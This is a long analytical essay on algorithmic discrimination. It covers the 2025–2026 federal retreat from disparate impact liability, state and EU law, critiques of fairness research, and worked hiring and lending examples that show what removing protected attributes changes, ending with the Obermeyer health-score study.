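On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce and which regulations they keep.

In employment, the change was in enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints under Title VII, had supported Mobley against Workday's first attempts to end the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency had cited its own guidance on AI and hiring, which it later deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every disparate impact investigation. One that closed concerned a complaint by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver,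 that Amazon's quotas left drivers no time for toilet breaks, which burdened women more than men. She sued the agency, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because she had no standing to challenge its priorities. Maatman and colleagues report that he suggested she could sue Amazon herself.

The Department of Justice (2025) went further with Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. A final rule, effective 10 December 2025, deleted the passages in its regulations that prohibited unintentional disparate effects. The rule applies to everyone the department funds, including many police forces. The department had been the main enforcer of the deleted passages because the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under them. A resident who believes that a police force's software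 burdens one race more than another can no longer ask the department to act on the effects alone.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2026), amended the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The new text removes the "effects test" and states that the act does not recognise disparate impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects, which define such an effect, set out what can justify it and allocate the burdens of proof. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026)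 points out that HUD did not call disparate impact claims invalid. The department proposed to leave the matter to the courts.

The Justice Department gives the fullest reasons. It argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that an agency may not prohibit by regulation what the statute permits. It also sees a constitutional problem, because an organisation that is liable for unequal results has to measure them by race and will then be tempted to change them by race, which the Constitution forbids. It adds that organisations may not know about a disparity until they have paid for an investigation. The department bases these arguments on the executive order's principle that the law guarantees equal opportunity and treats people as individuals. Freeman described much the same picture of society when he explained why courts overlook conditions.

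Critics dispute the history and the consequences. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the effects test had been in the lending regulation since 1977 and the act's legislative history shows Congress wanted it. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* acknowledges that the protection against discriminatory effects would survive in housing, but predicts that people would find it harder to use without a regulation to guide the courts.

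The government's statutory argument is strongest for Title VI, which the Supreme Court has said covers only intentional discrimination. It is much weaker in employment, where Congress enacted the disparate impact test, and in housing, where the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015. Critics tend to underrate the argument about incentives. Freeman himself noticed that *Griggs* gave employers a reason to watch their racial numbers. But an employer can also reduce its risk by dropping a requirement it can't justify, which doesn't require treating any applicant according to race.

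### States that kept liability for effects

State law has become more important as federal agencies withdraw. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules for lenders, so a bank that satisfies the federal regulator may still break state law. California has applied its employment discrimination rules to automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut passed a law that prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims from 1 October 2026.

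In June 2026 Lin allowed applicants who live outside California to sue Workday under California law, because they alleged that the company designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. She added that Workday would be responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, before anyone complained, to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Some of Freeman's successors have proposed a duty of care as a standard between blame and effects alone. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before the duty could take effect, and pressure to narrow it continued. In a further executive order in December 2025, President Trump objected that the act might force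 models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. But a hiring score is true or false only in relation to the label its developers chose, so the objection is weaker than it would be if a model's original output were simply the truth.

### Correcting for race after SFFA v. Harvard

A developer who finds a disparity may want to remove it by using race in the model, but American law restricts this more tightly than leaving the disparity alone. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race in admissions. The universities said they wanted the benefits of a diverse student body, but the Court considered those benefits too vague for judges to measure. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but a university must judge them on what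 that shows about them as individuals. The case did not concern algorithms or private employers, but it confirmed that a good purpose does not exempt a racial classification from the Court's strictest review.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, had already warned that many standard fairness techniques would fail under this approach. For example, a lender might set a lower credit-score threshold for Black applicants so that those who would repay are as likely to get a loan as other applicants who would repay. Ho and Xiang compare this to the University of Michigan's old system of giving minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003. Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race in 1991. Ho and Xiang doubt that a court would accept even the safer-looking method of using race to train the model but not to make decisions,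 partly because it can reduce accuracy without making the model fairer.

Ho and Xiang draw on government contracting cases, in which the Supreme Court has allowed explicit racial remedies, even numerical ones, if a public body has strong evidence that it is making up for discrimination in which it took part. On that basis, they propose that an institution estimate how much of a present disparity its own past discrimination caused and adjust its algorithm by that amount. Suppose a city's hiring model scores Black applicants nine points lower on average, and the city can show that its own past discrimination accounts for three of those points. The city could correct for those three points but not for the other six, which might come from schools, lenders or other employers.

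Ho and Xiang's approach keeps the link between violation and remedy that Freeman criticised in the school cases. They know it is limited but defend it as the best legal ground available. It has an advantage over colour-blindness because it gives institutions a reason to investigate their own past. SFFA does not rule it out, since the Court still accepted remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. But a statistical estimate of a city's share may not be specific enough, and few city lawyers would want to document the city's violations to test whether it is.

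Kim thinks Ho and Xiang conceded too much. By defending bias correction as affirmative action, they assumed that it discriminates against white people and so needs a special justification. Kim argues that much of it does not discriminate. A developer might collect more data because the training set contains too few Black workers, or stop using supervisors' ratings as the label because the supervisors were biased. In both cases the developer has thought about race but has not sorted any applicant by it. Nor has anyone lost something they were entitled to, because building a model involves many choices that each change who ends up near the top, and there is no correct ranking from which the fairer model departs.

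Kim's argument answers the complaint of Freeman's "innocents", who see a remedy as punishment for something they did not do. Its main difficulty is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well. But timing may matter more than motive. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who improves a model before anyone applies is in a much better legal position than one who reruns it because of the racial makeup of the people it selected.

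Kim accepts that some corrections are probably unlawful and that others are legally uncertain, especially when the model has access to race while scoring people. She wrote before SFFA, and a court hostile to race-conscious design could extend that ruling to the choices she defends. But SFFA was about how universities treated individual applicants, and Kim's clearest examples do not treat any applicant differently. Like other repairs to a model, though, her examples do not remove disadvantages that other institutions caused.

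### European law

In the European Union, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As with disparate impact, the claimant need not prove intent. In 2015 the Court of Justice applied the idea to a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for customers to read, in a mostly Roma district, and below two metres elsewhere. The complainant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma, but the court held that she could rely on the law because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. The ruling comes fairly close to treating discrimination as a condition of life in a place, although she still had to bring her claim against a company.

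Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, meaning that it should reduce existing disadvantage as well as prevent new unfair treatment. To assess which fairness measures suit this aim, they distinguish "bias-preserving" measures, which accept the pattern in the historical data as their standard, from "bias-transforming" measures, which do not.

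One way to tell them apart is to imagine a model that predicts every label correctly. If half of one group and a fifth of another have the outcome, the model flags those same proportions. It fails demographic parity because the proportions differ, but it satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group. Equalized odds is therefore bias-preserving.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure for decisions in an unequal field should have to justify the choice. Their proposal applies Freeman's distinction directly to fairness measures, because it requires a justification from those who treat the present as neutral. Whether the requirement is appropriate depends on how the labels arose. In cancer screening, for example, a doctor normally wants a model that reproduces the true pattern of disease. European law also limits preferential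 treatment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave jobs to women over equally qualified men in departments where women were under-represented.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and education, whether or not a victim brings a claim. These duties include examining training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and taking measures to prevent them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

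To look for racial bias, a provider needs data on people's race, which European data protection law normally bars it from using. The AI Act as passed in 2024 makes an exception for high-risk systems. Their providers may use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Data protection law does not list sex and age as sensitive data, so a provider can test for disparities by sex or age without the exception.

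## How fairness research looks for a biased source inside the system

Even the effects test in American law requires applicants to name a practice that caused the disparity. Hoffmann saw a similar pattern among researchers working on fair algorithms, who now looked for a faulty dataset or model instead of a prejudiced person.

### From bad actors to bad data

Hoffmann starts from the two requirements that Freeman identified in the case law, fault and causation. Some accounts of algorithmic discrimination keep both by tracing a biased product to the "blindspots" of the people who built it, and they recommend a more diverse team or training on unconscious bias. Hoffmann objects that such training treats bias as something that entered people from outside and can be removed in a few seminars, although society keeps cultivating it.

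Many researchers accept that algorithmic discrimination is often unintentional. Hoffmann argues that this doesn't go far enough, because researchers who no longer require a bad actor to be at fault still require a cause. They expect to find a single mechanism that produced the unfair result, and they expect the unfairness to end when somebody removes it. They treat anything they cannot trace to such a mechanism as someone else's problem or an accident of history.

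This step in the argument is sound, because whether anyone intended the discrimination doesn't settle whether it has a single removable cause. But the comparison with law is less damning than it may appear. This research examines a tool rather than anyone's motives, so it is closer to *Griggs*, the ruling Freeman preferred, than to *Washington v. Davis*.

Hoffmann gives examples of researchers and others assuming a single removable cause, including press coverage, a White House report and some well-known papers, but does not count how common the assumption is. One of the examples partly contradicts her claim, because it describes discrimination with no broken component to find. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst wrote in 2016 that data mining can discriminate when it goes "right", since an accurate model reproduces existing prejudice.

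Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, finds that papers motivated only by concern about racism often call their subject "bias". Watson-Daniels accepts the word when a method covers many attributes, but thinks that otherwise it hides the problem. The word also makes it easier to assume the discrete source that Hoffmann describes, because "bias" is already a statistical term for an error that an engineer can measure and correct.

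Hoffmann describes two further limits that fairness research shares with the law. Both fields tend to examine one axis of disadvantage at a time. Crenshaw showed that courts compared Black women's claims with the experiences of Black men or white women, and so missed discrimination specific to Black women. Testing more combinations of race and sex helps, but it does not explain how institutions create these categories or who benefits from them. Both fields also concentrate on a narrow set of goods (rights, opportunities and resources), so they barely address insults to people's dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for "black girls". Hoffmann discusses only American ideas of discrimination and adds that none of the limits is absolute or impossible to overcome.

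### A hiring model from question to remedy

Suppose a call-centre company screens job applicants with a model, trained on its personnel records, that predicts who will stay for at least a year. In the first round, the model recommends 300 of 1,000 white applicants for interview (30%) and 90 of 500 Black applicants (18%). Suppose also that Black employees do leave sooner, mainly because supervisors give them the worst shifts. The company asks a team of fairness researchers for help.

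The team will probably ask whether the model is biased against Black applicants. It could instead ask why Black employees leave, or whether the model is good at finding people who can do the job. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critiques of fairness research and sorts them into nine themes, including how researchers formulate problems. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, whose work Weinberg summarises, warn of a tendency to favour whatever is easiest to quantify. In this example, the company predicts how long people stay because its files contain their employment dates.

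Asking only about bias can also leave a useless tool in place, because software can be arbitrary and still treat every racial group alike. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) points out that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, they got a much higher score for the same video by digitally adding a bookshelf to the background.

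Next, the team has to decide what belongs to the system it is studying. Usually the system is taken to start with applications and end with recommendations. Andrew Selbst and colleagues, also in Weinberg's survey, call this the "framing trap", in which a study leaves out part of the system where fairness has to hold. At the call centre, it leaves out the supervisors and everyone who never applied. *A broader view of discrimination* cites an observational study of mostly white firms in which a Black hire was nearly 75% less likely when firms recruited through employees' referrals than when they used newspaper advertisements. If the call centre recruits through referrals, many Black workers who would have wanted the job may never have heard of it, and no test of the model's recommendations will reveal that.

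The team then checks the dataset and finds that its label, the date on which each person left, is correct. If the label had been supervisors' ratings, the team might have found prejudice in them and chosen another. *A broader view of discrimination* points out that education can also predict performance without any measurement error to correct, if richer families can get better schooling and that schooling builds real job skills. "Bad data" can mean false records or true records of an unjust workplace. The team can correct false records. It can also give some of the true ones more weight in training, but that will not change anyone's shifts.

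The standard fairness measures narrow the study again, because they compare groups at a single decision. Demographic parity would reveal the gap between 30% and 18%. Equalized odds might not, since the model could recommend the same share of future stayers in both groups, and the same share of future leavers. Even when error rates are equal, errors can harm some people more than others. Hoffmann notes that a person with money and time is better able to contest a wrong decision. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use automated personality tests and similar tools to fill low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. Poorer people therefore bear most of the harm. A measure applied to one employer's model cannot show this, because it does not compare call-centre applicants with people applying for better jobs elsewhere.

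If the team has assumed that the source is in the model, it will look for a solution there too. It could set separate cut-offs so that the model recommends 26% of each group, or 260 white and 130 Black applicants, which keeps the total at 390. Forty more Black applicants would get an interview, which is a real gain for them, though a court might object to the separate cut-offs. But those who get jobs will also get the bad shifts. *A broader view of discrimination* warns that corrections like this imply that new employees should cope with a hostile workplace and perform as well as colleagues who don't face the same conditions. Sharing the shifts fairly would address the reason people leave, but that is a management change that no fairness measure would have required.

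The team could have traced the problem to the shifts using the same numbers. *A broader view of discrimination* recommends treating fairness measures as diagnostics, at least at first. The gap between 30% and 18% is then a reason to find out what is happening to Black employees. Hoffmann's criticism applies to a team that adjusts the model until the gap disappears and then stops.

Sometimes the source of the bias is inside the system. *A broader view of discrimination* describes a 2019 study of software that identifies high-risk patients. The software gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients with the same conditions. Developers can fix this by choosing a better label, but they would still not know why the spending differed. Narayanan mentions Amazon, which scrapped a résumé screener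 after finding it was biased by gender. He thinks such cases are few, but says that when a discriminatory algorithm was the whole problem, companies and governments were generally willing to fix it, usually under public or legal pressure.

### Whether equal outcomes count as anti-classification

In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (2024), Keswani and Celis argue that mainstream fairness methods follow anti-classification, the principle behind the colour-blind reading of *Brown*. They would prefer the field to aim for anti-subordination, which requires dismantling practices that keep a group in a lower social position.

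A typical fairness method takes a large set of possible models, excludes those that fail a fairness test, and searches the rest for the most accurate one. Keswani and Celis call this exclusion anti-classification, whether the test forbids the use of race or requires equal selection rates or error rates. In their view, all these tests share the individualist idea that race should make no difference and only a person's relevant merits should count.

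The call centre shows the difficulty with this. To recommend 26% of each group, the company has to treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their race, which the colour-blind reading of *Brown* forbids. Keswani and Celis acknowledge that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel use "anti-classification" more narrowly, to mean not using protected attributes or their proxies. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat equal performance across groups as a different goal, because achieving it often requires treating the groups differently. Keswani and Celis defend their broad usage by noting that the legal meaning of the term is unsettled and depends on context.

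If Corbett-Davies and Goel are right, critics can say that developers who delete race from the data repeated the law's colour-blindness, but they can't say this of the whole field, because other developers use race to equalise results. The narrower definition would also weaken Keswani and Celis's argument that fair algorithms fail in the same ways as anti-classification policies. Many of their examples are failures of parity measures, which the definition treats as a different approach, so the resemblance would need a separate explanation.

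The narrower definition seems better for a comparison with American law, where a case can be decided by whether an institution ignored race or used it. But Hoffmann's argument does not depend on the choice of definition. A developer who uses race to equalise interview rates is still correcting one decision by one company. Similarly, Keswani and Celis object that anti-classification addresses only the policies of individual decision-makers. That objection also applies to many parity methods, whatever one calls them.

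### Why the fairness frame prevailed

Narayanan, who wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Barocas and Hardt, describes the work as five years of growing disillusionment. He asks why disparities between groups became the dominant concern about automated decisions, rather than whether a state should detain defendants for crimes they have not committed, or whether people can appeal when software flags them for welfare fraud.

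He thinks different groups had different reasons for focusing on discrimination. Computer scientists and statisticians could set aside the organisation around an algorithm and work on a clean mathematical problem. Legal scholars found new puzzles under well-established statutes, and businesses wanted to avoid liability under those statutes. Journalists could rely on a moral intuition, because people react more quickly to discrimination than to a missing appeals procedure. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS set off a long academic debate about whether unequal error rates matter, but the debate had little effect on public opinion.

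Vendors had their own reason to accept the frame, which threatened them much less than demands for systemic reform did. They could make technical adjustments, pass an audit and advertise the result. Narayanan also thinks the frame appealed to advocates because it presented redistribution as the enforcement of existing law, which seemed to avoid a political fight. He considers this a mistake because someone still has to decide how strongly to correct a disparity, and no formula can settle that for the public.

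This is an insider's interpretation, and Narayanan admits that he is generalising broadly. Weinberg gives one piece of evidence for it. The US National Science Foundation and Amazon jointly ran the programme that funded her survey. In its call for proposals, the programme assumed that AI is beneficial and presented fairness as one of the qualities that would get people to accept it. A single call for proposals is weak evidence, and the programme also funded a survey in which Weinberg criticised its assumptions.

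If Narayanan is right, law was only one of several influences. Researchers who wanted a tractable problem might have limited their analysis to the algorithm even if American courts had never looked for perpetrators. The resemblance Hoffmann describes could then be partly a coincidence.

There is some evidence that fairness research inherited its narrow frame directly from antidiscrimination law. Weinberg cites work by Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell showing that disputes over educational and employment tests, which followed the civil rights legislation of the 1960s, led researchers to define fairness mathematically for subgroups. Those researchers found that some definitions conflict, decades before COMPAS. But Weinberg also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who describes a different origin. When civil rights and feminist campaigners challenged the way insurers classified people by risk, the industry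 tried to avoid regulation by arguing that fairness was a technical matter of accurate prediction. On this account, part of the narrow frame came from companies resisting antidiscrimination law.

People outside fairness research often look beyond the software for the source of discrimination. For *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, Peña Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations. Pilot interviewees did not recognise the term "algorithmic discrimination", so the researchers asked general questions about technology and discrimination instead. Many of the organisations began with the experiences of a marginalised group and regarded software as one part of a larger system of oppression. Organisations with more technical expertise concentrated on process and tended to avoid analysing systematic injustice. The researchers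 chose organisations for variety and found some through referrals, so the interviews do not measure how common each view is, but they suggest that people with technical training adopt the technical frame more readily.

### How common structural work is

The field's textbook is a good counterexample to Hoffmann's argument. Its chapter *A broader view of discrimination* divides discrimination into three levels, which are structural (schools get more money because they are in wealthy areas), organisational (a company relies on referrals) and interpersonal (a recruiter is prejudiced). It says that only a small fraction of the possible fairness interventions are technical, and it cites Hoffmann on the narrowness of law.

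More recent papers try to bring structural causes into the technical work itself. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes measuring these causes through social determinants. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing systems whose errors both fall more heavily on minorities. One uses cameras to detect a crime in progress, and the other predicts crime from historical patterns. The predictive system seems less fair, and the paper argues that this is because the system's data would not count as evidence without structural injustice. The call centre's model would have the same defect to the extent that race helps it predict who will leave only because of how supervisors assign shifts.

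The word "structural" can also mean something broader than unjust disadvantage produced by institutions and past events. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises traditional fairness research for treating people as isolated data points, and studies networks and hierarchies instead. It uses "structural" for any setting in which relationships play a central role in shaping outcomes, including biased patterns of connection between people.

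Nobody seems to have counted how many fairness papers investigate structural causes, but several surveys offer related evidence. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) classified papers from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and AIES, the two main conferences on the ethics of AI. The share that dealt with concrete matters, such as real applications or people's experiences, rose from 41% to 59%. At AIES, 49% of the papers were "agnostic" about disparities, although that share fell over the period. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) quotes a four-year analysis of FAccT that found an outsized focus on quantitative fairness work over wider questions of policy. It also says that historical and structural disparities had begun to receive more attention.

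*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) reviewed papers on intersectional fairness, where one would expect structural analysis to be common. Of the papers that cited the scholarship on intersectionality, 64% engaged with power, compared with 25% of the others. Reading outside computer science may have led researchers to engage with power, or researchers who already cared about power may have been more likely to read that scholarship.

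These figures support Hoffmann's description of a tendency, but not a claim about the whole field. They may also make the field look better than it is, because a paper can discuss power in its introduction and still propose a new cut-off as the remedy. The conference counts stop in 2021, so they cannot show whether the newer structural papers are typical.

Narayanan attributes the numbers to a division of labour. A "second wave" of research took a more structural approach but engaged less with the technical details of algorithms. As a result, researchers in this wave mostly ask blunt questions, such as whether anyone should build a given system at all. He considers these questions vital, but a manager at the call centre who had already bought the software would find much less research on how to redesign the hiring process around it.

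## What removing a protected attribute changes and what it leaves in place

A lender worried about discrimination can delete group membership from its data, delete the other data that reveal it, or require equal approval rates for every group. These are all ways of neutralising an attribute, or trying to stop it from affecting a model's decisions or their statistics. Hoffmann objected that such repairs do not change the causes of inequality. This is easy to check in an invented example with a single known cause.

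Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank that can afford 1,000 loans. For decades, sellers and lenders kept B's families from buying homes, so those families had less wealth to pass on. As a result, 700 of A's applicants have high savings, but only 300 of B's do. In both groups, high savers repay 90% of the time and low savers 50%. The bank lends to every high saver, so it makes 700 loans to A and 300 to B, with 70 expected defaults in A and 30 in B.

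### Leaving the attribute out

The developer deletes the column that records group membership and retrains the model. The savings and repayment records stay the same. The scores also stay the same, because group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the model has a person's savings. The bank therefore makes the same 1,000 loans to the same people.

Group B does worse even if we count only the people who would repay. In B, 620 applicants would repay a loan (270 high savers and 350 low savers), but only the 270 high savers get one, or 44%. In A, 630 of the 780 applicants who would repay get a loan, or 81%. The bank turns down most of B's good borrowers because they have low savings and it cannot tell them apart from the low savers who would default.

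Lam's *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) represents this kind of case as a chain of causes: group membership affects people's circumstances, which affect the data, which affect the decision. Deleting the column removes any direct link between group and decision, but the bank's model had no such link, and group membership still affects the decision through savings. Lam argues that people disagree about whether this indirect effect is unfair because they disagree about what caused the difference. Someone who thinks low savers were careless with money will find the blind model fair. In the invented example, exclusion from home ownership caused the difference, but real lenders rarely know how much of a gap such a history explains.

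Removing an attribute can also change a statistic when nothing it measures has changed. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, rates dialysis centres partly on how many of their patients die. In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data used in those ratings. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) reports that thousands of centres could now appear better or worse, even if their treatment of patients has not changed. The new ratings could still affect patients, who may use them to choose a centre.

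### Removing proxies

Harned and Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, describe an employer that withheld more than the protected attribute. In 2012 Xerox hired a company called Evolv, whose software recommended job applicants who were likely to stay. The software did not receive applicants' race, but one of its best predictors was the distance between an applicant's home and the office. Xerox realised that this distance could act as a proxy for race and withheld it too. Applicants who lived far away no longer lost points for it, but they still had the same journey to work.

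In the bank's case, savings are the proxy. If the developer deletes them too, the model has nothing left to distinguish one applicant from another, and it gives everyone the average score of 0.7. The bank then draws 500 names from each group by lot. The expected defaults are:

Group A: 500 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 110

Group B: 500 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 190

The lottery satisfies demographic parity, since half of each group gets a loan. It also satisfies equalized odds, because every applicant has a 50% chance, whether or not they would repay. It fails only calibration within groups, because everyone has a score of 0.7, but 78% of A's applicants would repay and 62% of B's.

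Under the lottery, total defaults triple from 100 to 300. Group B receives 200 more loans than under the original rule, but the number of its members who repay rises by only 40, from 270 to 310, while the number who default rises by 160. Half of B's high savers also lose the loans they would have had.

Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that most data carry some trace of past bias, so a developer who wants to remove every trace may have to choose between deleting everything and keeping biased data. If ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in a model, they see this as a warning sign that the system needs fundamental change, which an algorithmic solution would hide.

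Deleting information can sometimes improve predictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) studies models that learn from a substitute for the outcome people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. Including the neighbourhood in the model correctly raises that person's predicted chance of another arrest, but wrongly suggests a higher chance of another crime. A court trying to predict crime would therefore get better predictions from a model that leaves the neighbourhood out.

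They turn this into a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the substitute that the model learns to predict, Z the information a developer might drop, and X everything else in the model. If the predictions are linear in Z, dropping it improves the prediction of Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

The condition is that, among people who are otherwise alike, the information is correlated with the substitute in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. A developer can usually calculate the first correlation but has to make assumptions about the second, because nobody has recorded the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony cases from one American county, but they had to simulate who went on to commit crimes. Whether including the neighbourhood helped depended on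 the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and crime. The bank's savings data do not meet the condition, because repayment is the outcome the bank cares about and savings predict it.

A developer can also rewrite a proxy instead of deleting it. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, propose adjusting the data to approximate a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no causal effects. The bank would then record 700 of B's applicants as high savers, as in A, although 400 of them actually have low savings. If the bank lent to all 400, the model would predict 40 defaults, but the bank should expect 200. Bothmann and colleagues suggest that society may want to take responsibility for the effects of ethnicity on people's lives, but in this example the bank would pay for the extra defaults.

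### Requiring equal approval rates

The bank can instead keep the savings data and require 500 approvals in each group, approving high savers first. In group A, it lends to 500 of the 700 high savers and expects 50 defaults. In group B, it lends to all 300 high savers and 200 low savers, and expects 130 defaults, 30 from the high savers and 100 from the low savers.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected defaults in A | Expected defaults in B | High savers before lending (A, B) |
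|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to all high savers, with or without the group column | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 | 700, 300 |
| Delete savings and draw lots | 500 | 500 | 110 | 190 | 700, 300 |
| Equal approvals, high savers first | 500 | 500 | 50 | 130 | 700, 300 |

This produces 180 defaults, far fewer than the lottery, with the same number of loans to each group. A bank that wants equal approval rates therefore does better to keep the information about savings. Compared with the original rule, 200 high savers in A lose their loans and 200 low savers in B gain them. Half of those low savers in B repay, and all of those who repay would have been denied loans under the blind model. The other half default, and whether the loan left them worse off depends on what happens afterwards.

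To do this, the bank has to use group membership in its decisions, which may be illegal. Harned and Wallach recommend a compromise in which the developer uses race to train the model but withholds it when the model scores applicants. They think this complies with employment law because it resembles auditing procedures the law already accepts. Ho and Xiang doubt that a court would allow it.

The compromise would not help in the loan example. Suppose the bank approves a share h of all high savers and a share l of all low savers, without knowing anyone's group. A's approval rate is 0.7h + 0.3l and B's is 0.3h + 0.7l. The two rates are equal only when h = l, so the bank would have to ignore savings and go back to drawing lots. The compromise could work better with more data about each applicant, but the bank would still have to rely less on whatever separates the groups.

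Fazelpour and Lipton argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most fairness methods share a limitation, which the table illustrates. Developers can change the data before training, the learning process, or the thresholds afterwards, but in each case they change only the algorithm. They leave out what caused the disparity, what the decisions will lead to, and who has a duty to address it. The methods start from a picture of a fair world, in which the groups would have equal rates, and push the real rates towards it. But B's low approval rate might come from low savings or from a prejudiced loan officer, and one adjustment will not suit both.

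A decision-maker can treat everyone badly and still produce equal rates across groups, as arbitrary hiring software can. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the details of any case.

The last column of the table stays the same because it describes the applicants before the bank lends to them. That supports Hoffmann's point, but lending rules can still reduce inequality, because a loan is itself a resource. People in B might use it to buy the homes that their parents could not. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) argues that parity is the wrong standard for structural racism and that an algorithm should be judged by whether its use worsens or reduces existing racial stratification. By that standard, equal approvals might be better or worse than the blind model, depending on how the loans affect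 the borrowers.

### A health score that did not use race

The best-known real case is the software that gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, but these researchers had the software's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records.

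They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for a programme that offered extra attention from nurses and more appointments. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

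The score predicted costs almost equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

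This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care. Poorer patients may have trouble getting transport or time away from work or children. Black patients may also trust doctors less, and doctors may treat them differently.

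The researchers simulated the effect on the programme by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is an estimate of the size of the disparity, not the result of a new model.

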